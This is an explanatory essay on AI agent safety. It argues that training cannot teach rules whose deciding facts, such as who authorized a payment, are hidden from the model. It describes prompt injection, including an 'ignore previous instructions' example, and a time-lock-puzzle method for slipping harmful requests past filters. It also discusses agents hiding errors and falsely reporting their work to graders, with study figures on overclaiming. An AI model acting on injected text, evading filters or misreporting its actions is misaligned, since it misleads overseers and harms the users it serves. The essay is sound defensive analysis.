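# Safety rules a model cannot be trained to follow because the deciding facts are hidden from it

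## What a model sees and what safety rules depend on

A safety rule for an AI system sets out what the system may and may not do. It may forbid the system to write insults, or to pay out a company's money without permission. Developers can train the model, the part of the system that produces text, to follow the rule, or they can write the rule into the ordinary software around the model. Training works only if the model receives the rule's *deciding fact*, the fact about the world that settles whether the rule allows a given action. The model receives this fact for a rule against insults but often does not for a rule about permission, because the fact is in a company's records, at a bank or in the mind of the person typing. Something outside the model then has to supply the fact or enforce the rule.

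### How an agent works

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot shows that text to a person. In an agent, the model's output can also run other software. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists four parts of an agent: the model; a harness, which is the set of instructions and guardrails the model runs under; tools, such as email or expense software; and an environment, which determines the files and systems the agent can access. Engineers also use "harness" for the program that runs the agent and controls what reaches the model.

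*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The harness first assembles a prompt, which is a list of general instructions, tool descriptions, a note on the agent's working folder and the user's request. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant) that indicates how much weight its content should have. Software converts the list into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model produces more tokens that form either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists files. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the list and queries the model again with the longer list. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user.

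Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* states that "the model never runs anything." The model also sees nothing of the world beyond its *context*, which is everything it receives as input when it chooses its next output, including instructions, documents and tool results. Information can drop out of the context because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the software replaces the context with a shorter version meant to represent it. A restriction that the user mentioned in the first hour remains only if the shorter version includes it.

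### What training can and cannot change

Training changes what a model outputs in a given context by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it. Developers either give the model examples of good answers, or score its answers and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Such a mapping can hold a lot, including general knowledge, like the fact that criminals often send false notices of changed bank details, and habits, like pausing before large payments. But training on last year's emails cannot store in the parameters who wrote the email that arrived this morning. If two situations give the model exactly the same input but the rule requires a different action in each, no training can make the model reliably right in both. Such *indistinguishable situations* are the basis of a formal test for whether a model can learn a rule.

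Training can also teach a model to seek a missing fact by asking the user or calling a tool that queries the company's records. This is often the most useful habit it can have, but the fact still has to come from the user's answer or the tool. Someone must have built the tool, and the records must contain the fact. *DeputyBench* (2026), which tests how agents in companies handle permission, separates the state of the world from the agent's evidence about it. The complete state of the world and the organisation's rules determine whether the agent may perform an action. The evidence gathered so far can support "allow", "deny" or "unknown", where "unknown" means it is too early to act. An action counts as a violation exactly when the condition for it is false, whether or not the agent checked. An agent that pays without checking and happens to be right therefore commits no violation by this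 measure, though a company would probably not want it to keep paying without checking.

### Ava's invoices

Suppose Ava, a finance manager, asks an agent to pay this week's supplier invoices. The agent has tools to read the firm's invoice inbox, look up suppliers in the accounting system, and send bank transfers. One email contains an $18,400 invoice from a packaging supplier, a notice that the supplier has changed banks, and a new account number. The agent's context now contains the firm's standing instructions, Ava's request, the tool descriptions, and the text of the emails. Whether the agent should send the money depends on four kinds of fact that it can't establish from this text.

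*Authorization* is whether a principal with the right to do so has permitted this particular action. A *principal* is a person, organisation or program on whose behalf the agent acts and to whom permissions attach; Ava is one. Perhaps she may approve payments up to $10,000, and anything larger needs the finance director's signature. Perhaps the director raised her limit to $25,000 last month. Her request reads the same either way. In general, according to *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), two runs of an agent can produce the same action from the same content, and only one of them be a violation, because the circumstances differ. (The paper's term for those circumstances is "execution context", which covers far more than the context a model receives.)

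Other permissions matter besides Ava's spending limit. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, count an action as over-privileged whenever it exercises more authority than the user granted. Ava asked for payments. If the agent also overwrites the supplier's bank details in the accounting system, it uses authority that she may not have meant to grant, or may not have had.

The model also cannot tell from the email whether the supplier wrote the notice. This is a question of *provenance*, which means where a piece of data came from and who was able to alter it. The sender's address is only text to the model, and even the right address does not prove who wrote the email, because a fraudster may have broken into the supplier's mailbox. False changes of bank details are a form of business email compromise. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put losses from business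 email compromise at $3 billion for 2025, second only to investment fraud. IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* advises never making a payment change without verifying it with the intended recipient. In practice, that means phoning a number the firm already had.

Agents face an added difficulty in *prompt injection*, which is text placed in data a model reads that causes it to act on the text author's wishes instead of its user's. In Anthropic's example, an agent searches an inbox where an attacker has planted an order to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term to 2022. He attributes the weakness to applications that join the developer's instructions and untrusted content in one prompt and then rely on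 the response as if a firm boundary separated them. The model receives both as a single sequence of tokens from which it predicts the next, with no separate channel for instructions.

Role labels cannot reliably show a model where a passage came from, because the labels are themselves tokens that an attacker can imitate (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026, *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, says Claude should treat instructions inside a shared email as information and not as commands. The rule is sensible, but it assumes that the model can tell which passages came from the email, and it doesn't settle whether the information is true. The notice in Ava's inbox could succeed by making a false statement, without giving any command.

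Ava's own request raises a similar doubt. A colleague at her unlocked laptop, or a thief with her password, could type the same words into the same session. Ava herself might ask for a list of suppliers' account numbers to reconcile the books or to sell the list. These are doubts about *identity and purpose*, meaning who is asking and why. Askell and colleagues accept that Claude typically cannot verify what people claim about themselves or their intentions. They suggest imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the response that is best across all of them. Some requests are harmless enough to grant even if most senders mean ill, while others are too dangerous to grant even if only one in a million does. This is a reasonable way to set a policy for all the senders, but it doesn't reveal which of them is typing.

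*Consequences* are what the transfer will do in the world. The payment may not be real, because a firm trying out a new agent can connect it to a practice copy of the banking system with the same tool descriptions and the same replies. If the payment is real, whether the firm can get it back depends on the banks and on how soon somebody notices. IC3 tells victims to ask their bank for a recall as soon as they recognise the fraud. Its Recovery Asset Team, which asks receiving banks in the United States to freeze the money, handled 3,574 incidents in 2025. Banks froze $507 million (61%) of the $833 million lost in those incidents. The wording of a payment request doesn't show whether the money will be frozen in time.

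### Rules whose deciding fact is in the text

People can usually tell whether a model's output is insulting just by reading it. They can therefore label examples, and a model can learn a rule against writing insults from those labels. Li and Zhao call this kind of harm content harm and describe it as a function of the output alone. The text of a request to transfer $18,400, by contrast, contains nothing harmful. Any harm depends on how the transfer relates to the permissions behind it.

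The harm disinformation does can depend on who asked for it, though some argue that it is equally harmful whoever asks. A teacher might use a sample in a lesson, while a campaigner might post the same text. *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on AI Snake Oil, extends the point to most misuse. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never receives, so a model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions where the content is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. But even a rule that seems to be about content can depend on a fact outside it. They had also given non-consensual intimate imagery as an example, and withdrew it when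 a reader pointed out that the model does not know whether there was consent.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, objects to blanket statements on either side and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment. The example of Ava's agent supports this. Training works well for keeping its emails to suppliers polite, but it is a poor way to protect the bank account.

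A deciding fact can also be supplied to the model, although Li and Zhao write as though the authority a user granted were always absent from its input. Ava's firm could have its software insert her current approval limit into the context before every request. Developers could then train the model to compare $18,400 with the limit. The figure might still be out of date, someone might state a different one in an email, or the model might get the comparison wrong.

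### Learned and architectural checks

In a *learned check*, a trained model makes the decision and has some chance of being wrong. The model can be the agent itself or a separate classifier, which only sorts inputs into categories. For example, a classifier might read Ava's inbox and flag suspicious notices. In an *architectural check*, ordinary code or the structure of the system makes the decision outside the model, and no model output can override it. An example is a payment program that compares the account number in each transfer with the firm's supplier register and refuses any mismatch. Security engineers use the term *reference monitor* for a small trusted component that every such action must pass through. The payment program does not read the email, so persuasive wording cannot change its decision. It does depend on the register being correct, and it will refuse payments to a supplier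 that really has changed banks until someone updates the entry.

Describing a limit in the context does not enforce it the way an architectural check does. Bolin explains that Codex inserts a message that lists the folders the agent may write to and describes the sandbox, which is software that restricts what commands can reach. The sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits, regardless of the message in the prompt.

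Security teams mostly agree on using both kinds of check, but disagree more about which to rely on more. Google's *Approach for Secure AI Agents* (2025) advocates combining deterministic controls with "reasoning-based defenses". David C wants designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, and adds that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

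For a chatbot the choice matters less. If Ava pastes the supplier's email into a chatbot and asks whether to pay, the answer goes to Ava, who knows her own limit and can phone the supplier before any money moves. An agent can send its request straight to the bank, without a check by anyone who knows the hidden facts. Engineers at Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the risk of such deployments depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do; training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with the agent's capabilities and access. Refusal, the usual safeguard in a chatbot, also loses much of its value. Li and Zhao argue that withholding a harmful text prevents the harm, but that an agent that refuses leaves its user stranded, and the safe course is usually to do the task within the authority granted. For Ava's agent, that could mean paying the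 invoices that raise no questions and holding back the $18,400 until somebody has phoned the supplier and confirmed that Ava may approve the sum.

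## Testing whether a rule can be learned at all

Developers can test on paper whether training can teach an agent a safety rule, before they collect any examples. They first write the rule in the form "the agent may perform this action only if this fact holds", where the fact is called the deciding fact. They then look for two situations in which the agent's context is the same but the deciding fact is true in one and false in the other. If such a pair can occur, the rule fails the test.

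The rule that Ava may approve payments only up to her limit fails the test, because the finance director can change the limit without changing a word of the agent's context. The same payment could then be allowed in one case and forbidden in another, with both cases looking identical to the agent. If the agent always looks up the limit before paying, its context includes the current figure and the two cases no longer look the same. The rule that emails to suppliers must be polite passes, because nobody can make a polite email rude without changing its words.

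The test should include only situations that can occur. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) gives the example of Alice, who sends Bob a message. If the network always delivers within one time step, Alice knows after that step that Bob has the message, but she would not know this if the network sometimes lost messages, even though she would have seen exactly the same things. A firm can use this by having its mail system pass on an invoice only after a clerk has matched it to a purchase order. The invoice's arrival then shows that a match exists, even though its text is the same as before.

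Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026) state the test in general form in *Task-Aware Identifiability*. An observer can always get a task right if and only if all states of the world that produce the same observation have the same correct answer. They give the example of a simplified camera that cannot use texture, motion or known sizes. Corridors of different depths produce the same image, so no network of any size can recover the depth from the image. They describe the underlying mathematics as standard and offer it as a way to diagnose where a system's errors come from.

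### The same words from two authors

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) applies this argument to agents. It separates model-level information, which the language model represents or produces (such as its probabilities, its refusals, or its guess about which passages are instructions), from system-level information, which exists outside the model (such as people's identities, their permissions, and records of who wrote what). Proposition 1 states that a deterministic defence, which always gives the same decision for the same input, cannot guarantee that it will block every unauthorized action if it relies only on model-level information and the user's request.

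The proof compares two runs of an agent that receives the same request in each. In the first run, the agent reads a document written by an authorized person. In the second, it reads an identical document written by an attacker. The requested action is permitted for the authorized person and forbidden for the attacker. The defence receives the same input in both runs, so it must make the same decision, which means either allowing the attacker's action or blocking the authorized person's. Only the record of who wrote the document could distinguish the runs, and that record is system-level information.

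A defence that refuses everything satisfies the proposition as worded, since it never admits an unauthorized action. The proof therefore shows only that a defence cannot be both safe and useful on such a pair. Because they want a guarantee, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also assume that the model may behave as badly as possible, but a well-behaved model fails on the pair too.

Choosing at random does not help an agent distinguish a legitimate request from an attack that looks the same. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) proves that any policy must act with the same probability in two situations the agent cannot tell apart. If the agent acts 30% of the time, it carries out 30% of the attacks and blocks 70% of the legitimate requests. In one of the paper's examples, an email asks an agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been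 waiting since Monday and might take its business elsewhere. Confirming serves the user if the story is true, but carries out an attack if someone invented it. The theorem does not establish that every deployment contains such a pair. That depends on what the agent can verify, so whoever applies the test has to look for pairs rule by rule.

Moses proves more generally that if a fact is a necessary condition for an action, then so is knowing the fact. An agent knows a fact, in this sense, if the fact holds in every possible situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. If an agent acts without knowing the fact, there is a possible situation with the same input in which the fact is false. The agent's action depends only on its input, so it acts in that situation too and breaks the rule. Moses's example is a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough money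 in their accounts. If the machine loses its connection to the bank, it has to turn away even customers who have enough money.

Proposition 2 of *Conflux* describes a matching weakness in system-level facts. Two tasks can involve the same people, permissions and available actions but require different actions, so a program that sees only the permissions cannot choose between them. The firm's records may allow payments to both the packaging supplier and the cleaning company, but only the emails and Ava's request show which one is due money this week. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt derive a division of labour from the two propositions (Corollary 1), in which a component outside the model decides which actions are admissible and the model selects among them. Their own system builds the outside component from records of whose text influenced each action. They leave open whether every defence that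 mixes both kinds of information can be split this way without losing safety or usefulness.

The test also applies to checks outside the model, since their inputs are limited too. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) argues, under fairly strong assumptions, that a check which looks at actions one at a time cannot tell whether a whole course of behaviour is acceptable. For example, a program that caps each transfer at $10,000 will let through two transfers of $9,200 for the same invoice.

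### What the best possible rule costs

A rule that fails the test may still be worth training if mistakes are cheap or rare. Suppose a firm receives many payment requests that look identical to the agent, and a share *p* of them is unauthorized. Acting on an unauthorized request costs *L*, and refusing an authorized one costs *R*. If the agent acts with probability *q*, the average cost per request is

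*qpL* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*R*.

The expected loss is a straight line in *q*, so it is lowest at one end. The agent should either always act, with an expected loss of *pL*, or always refuse, with an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*R*. No rule based only on the identical text can have an expected loss below min(*pL*, (1 − *p*)*R*).

Suppose a wrongful payment costs the firm $1,000 (*L*) and a wrongful refusal costs $5 in staff time (*R*). If one request in 100 is unauthorized, always paying costs an average of $10 per request and always refusing costs $4.95, so the agent should refuse. The floor, the lowest average cost the agent can achieve without knowing which requests are authorized, is then $4.95. If one request in 1,000 is unauthorized, paying costs $1 and refusing costs just under $5, so the agent should pay and the floor is $1. The better choice switches when the share of unauthorized requests,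 *p*, equals *R*/(*L* + *R*), which here is about one in 200.

Over 10,000 requests, the $4.95 floor comes to $49,500, with an agent that never pays anyone. The $1 floor comes to $10,000, the cost of ten wrongful payments. That lower figure may rise, because *p* depends on what attackers do. If they find out that the agent pays every request of this kind, they will send more. An increase in the unauthorized share to one in 100 would raise the cost of paying tenfold.

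Looking the fact up can get the firm below the floor because it changes what the agent sees. A lookup that always gives the right answer is worth making whenever it costs less than the floor. With these figures, a phone call that takes $3 of staff time is worth making when one request in 100 is unauthorized, but not when one in 1,000 is. When more money is at stake, the call can be worth making even at one in 1,000. If wrongly paying the $18,400 invoice would lose the whole amount, and wrongly withholding it would cost $200 in late fees and bad feeling, the floor at that rate is $18.40.

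Asking helps only if the answer depends on the hidden fact. If the agent checks a new bank account by replying to the email that announced it, a fraudster who wrote that email will confirm the account. The firm needs an answer from someone the fraudster can't impersonate.

### Clues that help until someone copies them

Authorized and unauthorized requests often differ somewhat. For example, most emails from the real supplier might quote an earlier exchange with the firm, while most from fraudsters don't. A model can learn such a clue, but its gain from the clue has an exact limit.

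A check can err by granting an unauthorized request or by refusing an authorized one. Its *false-negative rate* is the share of unauthorized requests that it grants. The *total variation distance* between authorized and unauthorized requests measures how differently their texts are distributed. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible texts, between how often an authorized request falls in the set and how often an unauthorized one does. The distance is 0 if the two kinds of request are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap.

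Suppose a check grants the requests whose texts fall in some set. Its false-negative rate is the share of unauthorized requests that fall in the set, and its rate of wrongful refusals is 1 minus the share of authorized requests that do. The two error rates add up to 1 minus the gap between those shares. Since no gap exceeds the total variation distance, the sum is at least 1 minus that distance. *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (2026) states that the sum equals this limit for the best possible test, and the textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derives the same limit from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result about choosing between two hypotheses.

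Suppose 90% of authorized requests and 20% of unauthorized ones quote an earlier exchange, and the requests differ in no other way. The total variation distance between the two groups is then 0.7, so the error rates add up to at least 0.3. A check that grants every request with a quotation and refuses the rest reaches this limit. It wrongly grants 20% of unauthorized requests (the false-negative rate) and wrongly refuses 10% of authorized ones. But a fraudster who breaks into the supplier's mailbox can copy old exchanges. If 90% of fraudulent requests quote one, as real suppliers' requests do, the distance falls to 0 and the error rates add up to at least 1, which is no better than deciding at random.

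With the earlier costs of $1,000 and $5, the average cost per request is:

| Policy | 1 in 100 unauthorized | 1 in 1,000 unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $10.00 | $1.00 |
| Always refuse | $4.95 | $5.00 |
| Pay only if the email quotes an earlier exchange | $2.50 | $0.70 |
| The same policy after fraudsters copy the clue | $9.50 | $1.40 |

The clue is useful until fraudsters copy it, and roughly halves the cost when fraud is common. If the agent keeps trusting it after that, the firm does worse than it would with no clue. The same limit applies to chatbots, where anyone can copy the wording of an honest request.

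*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) applies this bound to a model's internal representations. When a model processes trusted instructions and untrusted content in the same way, the lowest possible error in telling them apart depends on the total variation distance between the distributions of their representations. This minimum error is above zero whenever the two distributions overlap.

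### Why more data and larger models do not lower the floor

The calculations above assume a decision-maker that knows every cost and probability exactly. Training data can help a model estimate these quantities, and a larger model may detect clues that a smaller one misses. Both can bring the model closer to the floor but not below it.

Jiao and colleagues separate four sources of error that call for different remedies. The information may never have reached the observer, or it may have arrived too weakly for the available observations to settle the question. The model may have lost it while turning the input into an internal representation, or may not yet have learned to use it. More training can help with the last two. If the information never arrived, neither more training nor repeating the same kind of observation helps, because two states that produce identical distributions for one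 observation also do so for a thousand. A vote among ten copies of a model on whether Ava's limit went up would contain no information about her limit. Jiao and colleagues note that an observer may overcome this problem by changing what it observes.

*Identifiability of Relational Queries in Multi-View Pretraining* (Thapa and Hernández, 2026) gives a database example of how small the necessary change can be. A company's billing system identifies customers by email address, while its support system uses internal customer codes. Someone asks whether any customer has both an overdue invoice and an urgent support ticket. Without a record of which address belongs to which code, the same bills and tickets are consistent with a world where the answer is yes and one where it is no. Any method that uses only these records must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however many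 records it has. Thapa and Hernández checked the proof of this limit by computer, and classifiers they trained ran into the same limit. Adding a table that links addresses to codes removes the ambiguity. The paper also gives an algorithm that searches for the smallest set of such additions.

A high test score is weak evidence that a model has learned a rule. If one payment request in 100 is unauthorized, a model that pays every request is right 99% of the time.

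### Four possible outcomes

The test sorts rules by what the model receives about the deciding fact.

| The deciding fact is | Example for Ava's agent | What training can do |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Whether the director raised Ava's limit, if no tool supplies it | Teach the agent to look it up, or to choose the cheaper of acting and refusing |
| Present but forgeable | A line in an email claiming that the director approved the payment | Teach the agent to use a clue that works until someone copies it |
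| Present and authenticated | Ava's limit, inserted by software that reads the firm's records | Teach the agent to apply the rule, with some errors |
| Present but too costly to compute | Whether a program hidden in an attached spreadsheet is harmful | Help only as far as the checker's computing power allows |

Whether a fact can be forged depends on who can write the text that conveys it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of provenance. Claimed provenance is the origin stated in the text itself. Role-based provenance is the text's position in the conversation format, such as the place for tool results. Authenticated provenance is an origin that something outside the text has established. If the same text could have come from either of two origins, the model cannot tell which from the text alone, so anyone who can write that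 text gains whatever extra trust the model gives the more trusted origin. For example, if a model trusts calculators more than users, a user can gain some of that trust by describing a number as a calculator's output.

Authentication changes this by adding something that an attacker can't write. For example, software can use a secret key to compute a short tag for each message, called a message authentication code. Someone without the key has almost no chance of producing the right tag for a forged message. Kawada and Kellis show that when software outside the conversation checks the tag, the total variation distance between the two origins approaches 1 and the lowest possible error approaches 0. The result of the check has to reach the model by a route that the attacker can't write to. If the software only adds the word "verified" to genuine emails, a fraudster can type it too. It is safer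 if the software removes unverified emails before the model reads them.

Even a model that receives the fact may fail to act on it. Kawada and Kellis tested twelve models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. On logic puzzles, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted that answer 93% to 100% of the time when solving the puzzle. Paying an invoice is a different task, but the result is a reason to test whether an agent obeys an authenticated limit as well as whether it can recite one. If the rule only requires comparing two numbers, the software that supplies the limit can also enforce it.

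Authentication is also limited because it verifies who wrote a message, but not who chose which messages the agent would see. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an attacker who controls a gateway that passes messages to the agent. The attacker forwards a harmless message from a trusted person and holds back a conflicting one from someone else. In Ava's case, the gateway might deliver the supplier's genuine invoice and suppress a colleague's note that the goods never arrived. The record of who wrote the invoice would be correct, but it would omit the attacker, who influenced the decision by withholding the note.

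### When the checker has too little computing power

A checker that can't do enough computation may fail to settle a question about a text, even when the text contains everything needed to settle it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove this for prompt filters, which read a user's request and decide whether to pass it to a model. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model. They argue this is realistic because a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model, and someone would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

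The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which let a sender lock a message quickly so that nobody else can open it without a set amount of computation. One such puzzle uses a number *n*, the product of two large secret primes. To solve it, the solver takes a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't speed up the solving. The sender knows the primes and can use them to get the same result faster.

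An attacker uses the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. With some further processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. Language models use random digits to choose among possible next words, so the attacker supplies these digits to a model that writes innocent prompts, and the output reads like any other innocent prompt. The model that receives it recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs for much less time than it takes to solve the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one. With enough time it could, because the prompt contains the information it needs, so the total variation bound does not rule out detection here.

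The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and it shows only that some models defeat every fast filter. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof may be contrived, since it has to look for hidden puzzles in ordinary prompts. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, and cite the theft of over $60 million in 2016 from programs on Ethereum, a digital currency network. They also prove that a filter that reads a model's outputs can fail even if it runs longer than the model, because how harmful an output is may depend on a computation that neither can carry out.

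Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make a model safe. This is a good reason not to rely on a small classifier alone to protect a much more capable model, but it concerns filters that must judge whether a text is harmful. The payment program's check of account numbers against the supplier register is easier, because stolen money still has to go to an account. Similarly, the firm can deal with the suspicious spreadsheet by never running programs that arrive as attachments.

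### Do people face the same limit?

One could object that all of this is also true of people. Ava cannot tell who wrote an email from its words, yet firms have trusted people like her with their money for centuries.

Moses applies his principle to a legal system that must never jail anyone for a crime they did not commit. To follow that rule, the judge or jury would have to know that the defendant is guilty. Real courts convict on evidence that leaves some doubt, and they sometimes jail innocent people. Training judges better may reduce their mistakes, but it can't give them evidence that nobody presented.

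Firms deal with the same limit by giving employees more ways to check a request and less power to act alone. A clerk can phone the supplier, visit the finance director, or remember that the director mentioned Ava's new limit at lunch. Banks and accounting departments also require second signatures because they don't expect a clerk to recognize every forgery. An agent with the same sources of information and the same restrictions would be in a similar position, except that a fraudster who finds wording that fools one copy of a model can send it to every firm that uses that model. An agent that receives only the text in the inbox has none of these other ways to check, and few firms would let a clerk in that position send $18,400.

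## When the people grading the model cannot see the fact either

A model may lack the deciding fact when it acts, and the person or program that grades its actions during training may also lack it. If only the model lacks the fact, it has to guess, and training can at best teach it the guess that is likely to do less harm. When the grader lacks it too, some of the grades are wrong, and training can push the model towards actions that only look right.

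Suppose developers train Ava's agent on practice invoices, and the graders read only the agent's report at the end of each run. In one run the agent holds back the $18,400 and reports that nobody has confirmed the new bank account. In another it pays and reports that it confirmed the account by phone, although it called nobody. The model has the deciding fact, because its context lists every tool call it made. The graders can't see that list, and many of them would give the false report the higher grade.

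### What graders see and what they believe

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of runs, software learns from their choices to score runs, and the model learns to produce runs that score highly. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states in one run, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards those states earn under the grader's own values. The model sees every state, but the grader sees only *observations*, such as a log file, and forms a *belief*, which assigns probabilities to the trajectories that could have produced them.

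Lang and colleagues assume that a grader who expects a return of *a* from one run and *b* from another prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*β*(*a* − *b*))), where *β* measures how consistently the grader picks the better-looking run. With *β* = 1, a run that looks 2 points better wins 88% of comparisons. Real people follow this rule less closely, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

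Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the graders had seen everything. It therefore favours the policy (way of behaving) with the highest *apparent value*, the average return that graders expect from what they see. The policy's *true value* is its actual average return. The two are related by the graders' errors:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the one that has the highest true value. In *deceptive inflation*, graders overestimate the policy more than the best one, and its apparent value is higher. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. In *overjustification*, graders underestimate the policy less than the best one, but the agent gives up some true value to make a good impression. In the paper's analogy, a PhD student spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much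 work they did, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

The paper's main theorem guarantees at least one of the two failures if each state always produces the same observation and the policy with the highest apparent value differs in true value from the best policy. The proof uses the equation above. If a worse policy looks better than the best one, graders must either overestimate it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification. The paper gives no general condition that guarantees a particular one of these failures.

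### A failed installation that leaves no trace

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The agent earns 1 point for the drivers and another 10 for CUDA, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. It can add a command that discards error messages, and it loses 1 more point if it hides a failure this way. The grader reads only the log. After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver installation, as it would if the agent had not tried to install CUDA.

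Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a grader who sees the short log thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped or hid a failure. Stopping has a return of 1 and a hidden failure has a return of −5, so the grader expects a return of −2. A failure that appears in the log has a return of −4. Hiding the failure therefore raises the return the grader expects by 2 points, although it lowers the actual return by 1.

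The table gives the average values for this case and for one where CUDA rarely works and the grader is more suspicious.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | CUDA works 50% of the time, grader's suspicion 50% | CUDA works 10% of the time, grader's suspicion 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | True 1.0, apparent −2.0 | True 1.0, apparent −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | True 3.5, apparent 3.5 | True −2.5, apparent −2.5 |
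| Tries CUDA and hides errors | True 3.0, apparent 4.5 | True −3.4, apparent −2.9 |

When CUDA works half the time, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, and graders score that policy 1.5 points too high. Hiding errors to get a higher score in this way is called deceptive inflation. RLHF would select the policy that logs errors openly only if graders believed a hidden failure was more than 83% likely.

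Making graders more suspicious does not always help, though. If installing CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but a suspicious grader assumes the short log is hiding a failure. RLHF then selects the policy that attempts the CUDA installation anyway and logs the error, which is overjustification. Similarly, graders who suspected every short report from Ava's agent could train it to phone suppliers about $40 invoices.

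### When feedback still settles the goal

If graders see everything, enough comparisons determine the return of every run up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. If graders see only part of each run, training software could still infer returns from their choices if it were given their beliefs about what happened. Lang and colleagues prove that this determines the returns up to a constant exactly when the *ambiguity* is zero. The ambiguity consists of all changes to the returns that some set of state rewards could produce and that leave the grader's expected return the same for every observation. Collecting more comparisons cannot reduce it.

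Some ambiguity in the CUDA example can never be resolved, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors. If the grader thinks the two cases are equally likely, adding 100 points to the value of one and subtracting 100 from the other changes none of the grader's choices. Software with a perfect model of the grader could still infer that discarding errors is very valuable.

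The ambiguity disappears in a similar example with NumPy, a Python library. By default the NumPy installer logs only errors, so a silent log means either that the installer succeeded or that the agent never ran it. Graders can identify all the other runs, and their choices among those runs determine the value of stopping early. The software can then calculate the value of a silent success from how graders rate the silent log.

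Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated graders, using two settings of each. Standard RLHF chose a wrong policy in all four cases. A version that modelled the grader's beliefs chose the best policy in three, failing only in the CUDA case with even odds because of the ambiguity. Ambiguity also remained in the other CUDA case, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. Their theory therefore explains only the two NumPy successes, which came in tiny environments where the software knew the grader's beliefs exactly.

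Small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, as long as there is no ambiguity. A harder problem is that people don't assign probabilities to whole trajectories. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a grader's belief by features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. In an early experiment, people watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it. Software that accounted for this mistake could treat their praise as praise for grasping. Lang and Forré show that a model of beliefs can work without matching the grader's own features, if it can represent every set of values and judgments that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such models from large AI models but have not tested this. Zolnouri and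 Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, find for a related problem that more comparisons reduce the sampling error but not the error from a wrong model of hidden states.

### Reports and records from working agents

Current agents' reports often don't match their actions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review sets of files and describe how they had done it, then compared the reports with records of the tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file untouched, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as touching a file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs the report was misleading, because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention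 that it had skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file. A grader with only the reports would have missed much of this, though the study doesn't establish that such graders caused the behaviour.

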